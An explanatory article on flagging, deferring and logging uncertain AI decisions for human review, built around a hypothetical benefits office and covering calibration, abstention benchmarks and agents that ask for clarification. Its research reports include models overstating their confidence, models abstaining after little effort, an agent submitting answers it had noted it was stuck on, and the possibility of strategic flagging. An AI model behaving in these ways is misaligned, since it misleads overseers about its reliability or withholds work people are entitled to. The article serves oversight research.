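# Flagging and logging uncertain or deferred AI decisions for human oversight

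## What flagged, deferred and abstained decisions are

Organisations use automated systems to decide more benefit claims, loan applications, content reports and other cases than staff could check one by one. Flagging and logging direct limited human attention to the decisions most likely to be wrong. The system marks the cases it is unsure of, or leaves them undecided, and stores a record of each decision for people to review. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1950s under names such as the reject option, selective classification and learning to defer.

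In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system decides 10,000 claims a week. One claimant sends in a form, a tenancy agreement and two payslips. The system adds up the income, finds it above the limit and produces a provisional answer of "refuse". Its confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, is 62%. This is below the office's flag threshold, the confidence level below which a claim goes to a person, so no refusal letter goes out. The next morning, a reviewer spends six minutes on the claim, notices that one payslip includes a one-off back payment, subtracts it and grants the benefit. The decision record, which is the stored entry for this one decision, holds the documents, the provisional refusal, the 62% confidence, the flag and the reviewer's reversal.

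### What stops the action and what only leaves a trace

Doubt about that payslip could have surfaced in other ways, and the claimant would have felt the difference.

In an abstention, the system gives no answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) writes this output as "don't know". Abstaining prevents the system from refusing a claim automatically, but it leaves open who decides instead, and the claim can sit for weeks if nobody picks it up. In a deferral, the system hands the decision to a person. Much of the recent literature on language models calls this escalation. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every action an AI agent takes includes an implicit choice to go ahead without asking. On that view, an agent that never asks for help is following a very bold escalation policy.

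A flag marks a decision for a person to review, whether or not the decision has already taken effect. It can accompany a deferral, as it did above. It can also be attached to a refusal that the office has already posted, in which case the claimant goes without money until somebody reads the flag.

Hesitation can also be visible to an observer, as when a system pauses, asks a question, or changes its answer partway through. This matters mostly for agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report on agents to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite measurements by the developer Anthropic in which agents checked in with users more often as tasks grew more complex. This suggests that agents ask more when tasks are harder, at least to some degree, but it doesn't show that they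 ask about the right things.

| What the system does | Does the refusal take effect? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | No, the claim stays undecided | An entry with no answer in it |
| Defers | Only if the reviewer confirms it | The provisional answer and the reviewer's decision |
| Flags the claim but acts anyway | Yes, at once | A mark that someone may read later |
| Pauses or asks a question | Not before the reply | The question and the reply, if the log keeps them |
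| Changes its answer partway | The final answer does | Both answers, if the log keeps the first |

How much the difference matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The office can reverse a wrong refusal and pay the arrears, though the claimant goes without the money in the meantime. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no later review can restore it. Bengio and colleagues recommend matching the form of oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. Their options range from approval before the action to monitoring while it runs and batch review afterwards. Only approval holds back every action until a person agrees to it.

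*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, separates two sources of doubt, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available information fits more than one answer, or when the model is too simple to capture the true pattern. The back payment is ambiguous if the payslip doesn't label it. More training data may not help, because the missing fact may not be in the documents. A case is novel when it is very different from anything in the training data, as with the first claimant paid through a scheme that began last month.

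Novel and ambiguous cases also tend to need different methods. A filter in front of the system can catch novel cases by comparing each claim with the training data, and it stops them before the system produces an answer. Catching ambiguous cases usually means checking how uncertain the system's output is. The design therefore affects what the office can store, because the record of a claim rejected by the filter contains no provisional answer for the reviewer to confirm or overturn.

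### One record, two purposes

The reviewer's reversal corrected one claim, and the record of it can also help later claimants. If the office collects three months of records and finds that reversals cluster on payslips with back payments, it can change how the system reads those payslips, so that later claimants will not need the reviewer to correct the same error.

These purposes require different things of the design. Correcting a case requires a fast review by someone with the authority to change the outcome. Even a perfect record does little to correct the case if nobody opens it until the claimant has lost the tenancy. Learning where the system fails can wait a month, but the office needs a broader sample that includes right and wrong decisions, both flagged and unflagged. If it studies only flagged decisions, it will learn only about errors in cases the system already treated as uncertain.

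Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between auditability, meaning that people can reconstruct what an agent did, and legibility, meaning that they can understand it. A full log of raw inputs and outputs may be enough for an investigator who has a week, but it is of little use to a reviewer who has six minutes.

### Counting good and bad flags

Of the office's 10,000 weekly decisions, 600 are wrong. The system flags 1,200 claims, and the two groups overlap only in part:

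| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 840 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 8,560 | 8,800 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of decisions the system makes without a flag, here 8,800 out of 10,000, or 88%. Flag precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, here 360 out of 1,200, or 30%. Flag recall is the share of all wrong decisions that carry a flag, here 360 out of 600, or 60%. The 840 right decisions with a flag are false flags, and the 240 wrong ones without a flag are missed errors. False flags are often reasonable, because answers with an accurately estimated 70% chance of being right will turn out right about seven times in ten, and each of them may have deserved a look.

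The flags' precision of 30% is five times what the office could expect from picking claims at random. A random selection of 1,200 claims would be expected to contain 72 errors, a precision of 6%. A system that ranked its own answers perfectly would put all 600 errors among the 1,200 flagged claims, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, the highest possible with 1,200 flags and 600 errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe such an ideal ranking, in which lower confidence always goes with a larger loss, and say that nobody should expect to achieve it.

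At six minutes per claim, reviewing every claim would take 1,000 hours a week, while reviewing only the flagged ones takes 120. If the office can staff only 80 hours, it must also do triage, which means deciding which flagged claims to review first and which to leave unreviewed.

The office would not normally have all the figures in this table. Reviewers check the 1,200 flagged claims and find the 360 errors, so the office can calculate precision from its ordinary work. Nobody checks the other 8,800, so estimating recall requires a random audit, a review of a random sample of the unflagged claims.

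If the system's confidence were accurate, the office could estimate the errors among unflagged claims with less work by adding up the system's doubt about each one (100% minus its confidence). A system is calibrated when its confidence matches outcomes, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the average confidence on the 8,800 unflagged claims is 99%. The estimate is then 88 errors, but the true number is 240, so this system is badly overconfident on the claims that nobody checks.

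Poor calibration does not always change which claims are flagged. If every confidence figure is a few points too high, the claims stay in the same order, so an office that always reviews the 1,200 least certain will pick the same ones. But an office that flags everything below a fixed threshold will flag too few. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with a fixed threshold, expected cost rises with the size of this bias, whether the figures are too high or too low.

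They also measured the size of the problem in eight language models, including smaller versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3.5, on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a test condition. The measurement is indirect because they inferred each self-estimate from how often the model escalated. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 38 points too low under one loan-approval condition and 27 points too high under one content-moderation condition, yet its average estimate was 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. An office that checked only the averages would have judged this model well calibrated.

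### From cheque readers to learning to defer

The formal study of such decisions began with machines that read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Print wears and sensors are noisy, so some characters are unclear. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave the machine one output for each character and another for "reject", then asked which rule minimises expected loss when a misreading carries a larger loss than a rejection, and a rejection a larger loss than a correct reading. The loss could also differ between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine.

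Chow's second paper, from 1970, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), states the rule in the form that most later work uses. The system rejects a pattern if the probability of its most likely character is below 1 − *t*, where the designer chooses *t*. A rejected character goes to a rescan or to manual inspection. Chow acknowledges that rejection also removes readings that would have been correct. In the benefits office, these are the 840 false flags.

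The same paper contains a result that bears directly on logging. Lower *t* by a small step, so that the machine rejects slightly more. Each newly rejected pattern had a chance of about *t* of being misread, so the error rate *E* falls by about *t* times the rise in the reject rate *R*:

*dE* = −*t* *dR*

Adding up these steps from zero gives the error rate from the reject counts alone, without anyone having to identify an error. Chow saw that this was practical because a machine can easily count its rejects, while finding its errors takes human inspection. But the derivation assumes that the machine uses the true probabilities, which means it is perfectly calibrated. This assumption failed in the sum above, which predicted 88 errors when there were actually 240. Chow knew that designers rarely have the true distributions and suggested testing the model by comparing the predicted curve with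 the observed one.

Later researchers focused on coverage rather than costs, partly because costs can be hard to specify. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and described its central trade-off as between risk and coverage. Risk is the error rate among the answers the system gives. For the office, that is 240 out of 8,800, or 2.7%, compared with 6% for all claims.

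Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the method to deep neural networks. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and an algorithm searches labelled examples for a confidence threshold that keeps the true error rate below it with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their network misclassified about 6.5% of pictures when it had to answer every time. When it could abstain, the method guaranteed an error rate of 1%, with probability 99.9%, while the network still answered more than 78% of the time. The guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a benefits office would lose it when the eligibility rules changed.

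None of this work looked closely at what happens after the hand-over. A rejection carried a fixed price, as if every case that reached a person met the same quality of judgement. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and named the result "learning to defer". Let *s* be 1 when the system passes a case on and 0 when it decides. Their objective adds up, over all cases,

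(1 − *s*) × (the system's loss) + *s* × (the reviewer's loss)

and trains the system to make the total small. Put a constant in place of the reviewer's loss and the older reject option comes back as a special case.

The change can reverse a decision about who should act. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under the older rule, it should pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Likewise, the benefits office's system is wrong on 30% of flagged claims, so handing them to reviewers reduces errors only if the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 30% of those same hard claims. If reviewers are wrong on 10%, the weekly total falls from 600 errors to 360, of which 240 are in unflagged claims and 120 are the reviewers' mistakes. The office can estimate the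 reviewers' error rate by placing claims with known answers, called seeded cases, in the queue.

Reviewer bias also affects which decisions a system should defer. If reviewers are harsher on one group of claimants, a less biased system should defer fewer of that group's claims. In experiments by Madras and colleagues, adapting deferral to the reviewer improved the accuracy or fairness of the system and reviewer combined, even when the reviewer was inconsistent or biased. However, the reviewers were simulated because real decision data were hard to obtain. The theory also treats the reviewer as a fixed function, but a person may judge claims differently by the hundredth of the day.

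Whether the office benefits from its 120 hours of weekly review depends on three questions. Do the records help people catch more errors, or repair the system sooner, than they would without them? Where should the threshold lie, given the time a review takes and the harm an uncorrected error causes? And can the office trust the flags, if a system might come to raise or withhold them based on their consequences rather than its uncertainty (strategic flagging)?

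## Measuring how uncertain a system is

A language model outputs text, and nothing in that text automatically measures how likely the answer is to be right. An engineer can derive a confidence figure, such as the 62% on the back-payment claim, from at least six signals, which may conflict on a hard claim.

In another claim from the same week, the claimant lets a room to a lodger, and the form doesn't show whether the rent counts as income. The claimant is under the limit only if the rent doesn't count. The system provisionally answers "grant" and, when prompted for a confidence figure, gives 95%. An engineer then runs the same claim nine more times, and only 6 of the 10 answers are "grant".

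| Signal | Reading on the lodger claim | Access it needs | Extra work per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% on the word "grant" | The model's output probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | 95% | Text output only | A few more words |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 6 of 10 | Text output only | Nine more runs |
| A second model's judgment | "Refuse" | Another model and the claimant's documents | At least one more run |
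| Classifier on internal activations | Closer to past errors than to past successes | The model's internal state, and past cases with known outcomes | Little, once it is set up |
| Hesitation in written reasoning | Rent added, then removed | The full reasoning text | Scoring the text |

If the office built its flags on either of the first two signals, the payment would go out unchecked. Any of the other four would probably send the claim to a reviewer.

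### How the signals work and where they fail

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. Engineers can measure uncertainty using the probability of the chosen token, the average of its logarithm over the whole answer, or the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. These measures take little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities. But a model can be confident about the next token even when the decision is unsound. Once the system has written "total income is below the limit", the word "grant" is very likely to follow, even if the system added up the income incorrectly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that commercial providers often withhold these probabilities, and cite evidence that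 training on human feedback distorts them.

Any model can be prompted to state its confidence as a number, but the numbers tend to be near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of the token probabilities separates their right and wrong answers substantially better than the confidence they report.

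Larger models' confidence scores can also cluster in a narrow range. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on questions with buried evidence, gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or above, with an average of 98.4%. Of those 118 answers, 81.4% were right. Flagging every answer below 90% would have marked five answers, four of them wrong, and missed another 22 wrong answers. The flag would have had 80% precision but only 15% recall.

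To measure agreement, an engineer runs the model several times with some randomness and counts how often the most common answer appears. With free text, the engineer must first group answers that mean the same thing. Ten runs per claim would turn the office's 10,000 weekly runs into 100,000, and ten is still a small sample. If the model gives an answer 60% of the time, ten runs could easily produce it four times or eight. Agreement also doesn't reveal systematic errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing and that models can reproduce common misconceptions. For example, a system that always treats back payments as regular income will refuse the claim in all ten runs.

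A second model can decide the claim independently or check the first model's work. Because errors are rare, even a good checker raises many false flags. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of wrong decisions and 90% of right ones. It would catch 540 of the office's 600 errors, but it would also flag 940 right decisions, for a precision of 36%. If both models misread the rule on lodgers in the same way, the checker won't catch the resulting errors.

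A weaker model can check a stronger one. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. A small open model starts each task and hands over to Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, when its uncertainty is high. The small model then follows Opus's work, and every third step the system checks the small model's internal state for signs of trouble. Opus working alone succeeded on 51.6% of the 31 tasks that triggered a warning, compared with 74.5% of the 137 tasks that the small model handed over without a later warning. The number of tasks is small, but the difference suggests that the two models found many of the same tasks hard. The method depends on this overlap, so it would miss any difficulty that only Opus has.

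The warnings come from activations, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its output. Wang and colleagues first run the small model on practice tasks and store its activations with the outcomes. They find the centre of the successes and the centre of the failures, then score each new state *h* by

*u*(*h*) = *d*²(*h*, successes) − *d*²(*h*, failures)

where *d* is a distance that allows for how the activations vary together. A high score means that the state lies closer to past failures. This reuses numbers the model has already produced, but it requires a model whose internals are open to inspection and a stock of cases with known outcomes. If the eligibility rules change, those cases may no longer be a good guide.

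A model's activations may hold information that doesn't appear in its text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a possible explanation from Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie along separate directions in the activations.

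The last signal is hesitation in the written reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test on unanswerable questions, found that models could express doubt in their reasoning and still give a definite answer. An office could flag such cases. However, when the researchers counted doubt in the reasoning as an abstention, precision fell, especially for s1, a model whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. For such a model, a hesitant phrase may be only a habit of style. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

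### Why a flag needs ranking first

If the system attached 94% confidence to every one of the 10,000 claims, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 9,400 of its decisions are right. But the scores would be useless for flagging because they would all be the same. If it instead gave 99% to every right decision and 98% to every wrong one, the scores for the wrong decisions would be far too high, but an office that flagged the 600 lowest would catch every error.

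A flag therefore first needs scores that rank wrong answers below right ones. Poor calibration makes fixed thresholds and error estimates unreliable, but it is easier to correct than poor ranking. The office can use past cases to rescale the scores, which changes what each score means but cannot separate two claims that received the same score.

Ranking is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. In the office, 60% of wrong decisions and 8.9% of right ones are flagged, so the flag alone has an AUROC of about 0.76.

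Real signals for agents can fall well short of that. Wang and colleagues measured how well token probabilities and activations predicted failure, both before a task began and at each step, for two open models:

| When measured | Model | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Nemotron-3 | 0.575 | 0.749 |
| Before the task | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| During the task | Nemotron-3 | 0.488 | 0.609 |
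| During the task | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The column for token probabilities favors that method because it shows the best result from several formulas in each setting. Even so, one of its two figures during the task is below chance. Activations did better in three of the four rows, though they were only modestly informative once the task was under way. For a third model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, increasing the number of stored past tasks from 40 to 99 raised the AUROC before the task from 0.70 to 0.77.

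Weak ranking can still be useful. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the full arrangement handed 64% of tasks to Opus and solved 73.7%, against 61.7% when the researchers chose a similar share of tasks at random. Without the later monitoring of Opus, the success rate was 67.9%, so choosing which tasks to hand over, and when, accounts for perhaps half of the twelve-point gap.

Most published measurements of stated confidence don't isolate ranking. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts that no model could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

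(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model does best on average by reporting its true belief. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated, but it tied for first to three decimal places. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it cannot show on its own whether a model's confidence is useful for flagging.

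The spread of the confidence figures is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6's figures covered the whole range and clearly tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. An office could use Opus's figures to rank claims finely, but Flash-Lite's would do little more than sort them into two groups.

Some models may even express more confidence in their incorrect answers than in their correct ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) measures this with a raw score, which is positive when a model expresses more confidence in its correct answers. The score was positive for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but negative for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. When the score is negative, flagging answers with low stated confidence could send reviewers to the correct ones. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet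 4.5 was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction, so an office that lets claimants argue with the system should record the system's confidence before the argument starts.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models give firm answers with little basis because of how developers train and grade them. Most benchmarks count only right answers. If a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores nothing. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore favor models that guess.

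Penalizing wrong answers discourages a system from guessing when it is unsure. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining earns zero, then answering with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the scoring of established benchmarks, because adding a few special tests for false statements would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

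Training experiments fit this account. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved over the first two stages, which trained the model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. It worsened after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check as correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which "I don't know" earned its own reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

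These results make the incentive a plausible cause, and developers can change it. They also mean that when an office buys a model, someone else's scoring has already shaped how readily it answers.

### Questions with no answer

A question that nobody could answer from the information given is a clear test of whether a system abstains when it should. In one example from AbstentionBench, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

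Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions had false premises, had no known answer, asked about matters of opinion, lacked essential details, or concerned facts that might have changed since training. They also made new questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

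Model size had almost no effect on abstention across the 20 models tested. Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average in a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Abstention worsened even in mathematics, where reasoning training raises accuracy. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models often invented one and then calculated correctly from it. Letting s1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or worse. An instruction describing when to abstain improved abstention with little loss of precision.

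Those models date from 2025 and earlier, and the newest ones often have the opposite fault, abstaining when they could answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports a test in which agents answer questions from four decades of satellite images. On questions with insufficient evidence, ten of the models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. On a set of answerable questions about recognising what the images showed, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Opus 5.5.

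Some of those abstentions look like a lack of effort. GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models typically abstained on recognition questions after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image, compared with five to ten calls when they answered. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. A reviewer who received such a case would have to do most of the work.

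Abstention rates can also reflect a model's general habit of abstaining more than the question at hand. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with another wrong one. With the right option present, abstention ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The rise was statistically clear for two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

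The satellite test results are much more favourable, perhaps because an agent can discover that an image or a record is missing. But a model has to know the subject to notice that every option in a list is wrong. The comparison suggests that the benefits office's system may be better at flagging a missing payslip than a rule it has misunderstood.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent faces the same choice many times in one task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts how research agents respond to vague requests into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of having noticed that the request was vague. A reviewer can at least check a stated assumption. Engineers can also have the agent report its uncertainty at each step, as in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), where a prompt makes the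 agent attach one or more uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 to every action.

The largest body of data from real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. The company analysed 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its own stops rose faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic then used Claude to group the reasons for 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

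| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
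| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops reflect doubt about the right answer. An agent that stops because it lacks a password, for example, may be quite certain what to do next. The 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections deserve as much attention, because some of them may be moments when the agent should have asked.

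Anthropic warns against reading too much into the finding that the agent stops more often as tasks become more complex. The agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. The data contain no independent judgment of which stops were needed, so nobody can use them to calculate the precision or recall of the stops.

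In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of missing information affects an agent's success. They removed a detail from each task, then supplied it after a fixed fraction of the expected work, whether or not the agent had asked. In one set of tool-using tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal after 10% of the work raised this to 78%, almost the 80% they reached with complete instructions. Supplying it after 30% raised the rate to only 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped. Supplying missing input data helped until about the halfway point, but doing so at 90% left agents worse off than never supplying it.

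In 300 further sessions, the researchers let the agents choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was missing, the agents that asked usually did so too late to get most of the benefit. These models are now a generation or more old, but asking late should still be a problem for newer ones, because the harm comes largely from the work already done.

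Newer agents have become much better at asking for help when they are clearly told it is available. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details withheld. Many of these gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question targets a real gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the database tasks without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

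The benchmark scores an agent's questions much as an office would score flags. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Their harmonic mean, called Ask-F1, is low for an agent that asks about everything. For example, an agent that asks fifty questions and finds 80% of the gaps with 8% precision scores only 14.5%.

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had every detail, and 17% when it had to ask for missing details. It asked for 23% of those details. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 91% to 39%, but its failures were different. In 45% of those the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A flag based on the written reasoning might have caught those cases.

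By 5 December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-5.4 at 10%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved within three attempts across both domains. Part of the rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the current list but had 24% in the older results. But the designers chose tasks that agents can almost never solve without asking, so a score near 80% means the best agents now ask for most of what they need. The score doesn't measure how many useless questions they ask, and an office would usually get one attempt at a claim rather than three.

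Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve this skill. They rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Under the per-question rewards alone, asking a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. The model became better at both asking questions and solving tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. The held-out tests had only 30 tasks in each domain.

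An agent's ability to know when to ask is only useful if it also acts when it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests both with 263 pairs of tasks, one calling for action and the other for holding back. In July, 17 models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Several stronger models have appeared since, but pairing the tasks still helps prevent an agent from looking careful by always stopping, as it can on simpler tests.

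How often a system asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses across 20,160 runs, comparing complete instructions with versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. With incomplete instructions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. An office that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore get about three times as many questions as it did in testing, or about a third as many.

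The hardest case was when the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain protected files. Agents then completed 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but no run both finished the task and respected the restriction. Huang and colleagues estimated that replacing every run in which an agent asked with a fully informed one would raise success only from zero to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked in roughly one run in 25. The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody gave them, but a benefits office has such rules too. If payments above a certain sum need a supervisor's signature and nobody has told the system, all six signals can show high confidence on a payment that breaks the rule.

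## What to record about each decision

The decision record contains the confidence figure, the model that produced it, the documents the model used, the threshold that applied that day, what the reviewer did, and how the claim turned out. Without the model, documents and threshold, the office can't make much sense of the confidence figure a month later.

### A filled-in record

The example below shows how the office might record the claim with the back payment, from the provisional refusal in March to a payroll check in May. The flag threshold in this example is 90%.

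| Field | Entry | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, 3 March, 16:12:07 UTC | Put events in order |
| Inputs | References to the form, the tenancy agreement and two payslips, with a hash of each | Rerun the claim on the same documents |
| Versions | Model 4.2, prompt 17, income rules of 1 January | Set aside errors that a later change has fixed |
| Provisional answer | Refuse | Judge whether the deferral changed anything |
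| Confidence | 62%, rescaled from a token probability of 81% | Check calibration, or redo the rescaling |
| Threshold in force | 90% | Explain why the claim went to a person |
| Flag and its trigger | Deferred, confidence below threshold | Separate doubt from other triggers, such as an unreadable scan |
| System's explanation | "Income is above the limit, but the February payslip is unusually high." | Give the reviewer a lead, which may be wrong |
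| Reviewer's verdict | Grant, because February includes a one-off back payment | Correct the claim and learn from the error |
| Reviewer and time taken | Reviewer 12, 6 minutes, provisional answer visible | Estimate costs and the reviewer's independence |
| Later outcome | 20 May, employer's payroll data confirm a one-off payment | Check the reviewer |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one digit on the payslip would change the string, so the office can show, without keeping a second copy, that the payslip on file is the one the system read.

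The confidence entry includes the method used to calculate the score because scores from different methods aren't comparable. If the office switched in April from token probabilities to agreement among repeated answers, average confidence could fall by ten points with no change in accuracy.

Nobody can fill in all these fields at once. In the draft international standard on AI logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a log consists of separate entries, each of which can hold a timestamp, source, event-type code, data and severity level. The example claim would produce at least three linked entries: the system's deferral on 3 March, the reviewer's reversal the next morning and the payroll check in May. Adding entries instead of updating one also preserves what the office knew at each point.

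### Provisional answers and unflagged claims

The system's provisional answer is useful even after a claim goes to a person and nobody will act on it. The office needs it to calculate the 30% flag precision, which compares each reviewer's verdict with what the system would have done. Without it, the office would know only that reviewers had granted or refused 1,200 claims. When the system abstains, engineers can still run the model in the background and store its answer where the reviewer can't see it.

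The comparison also depends on the reviewers. Suppose they misjudge 10% of flagged claims, whether the system was right or wrong. They would overturn 324 of the 360 wrong answers and 84 of the 840 right ones. The office would count 408 reversals and estimate the precision of its flags at 34% instead of 30%. Later outcomes can correct part of this, but they reveal wrong refusals more often than wrong payments because claimants who receive money by mistake have no reason to appeal.

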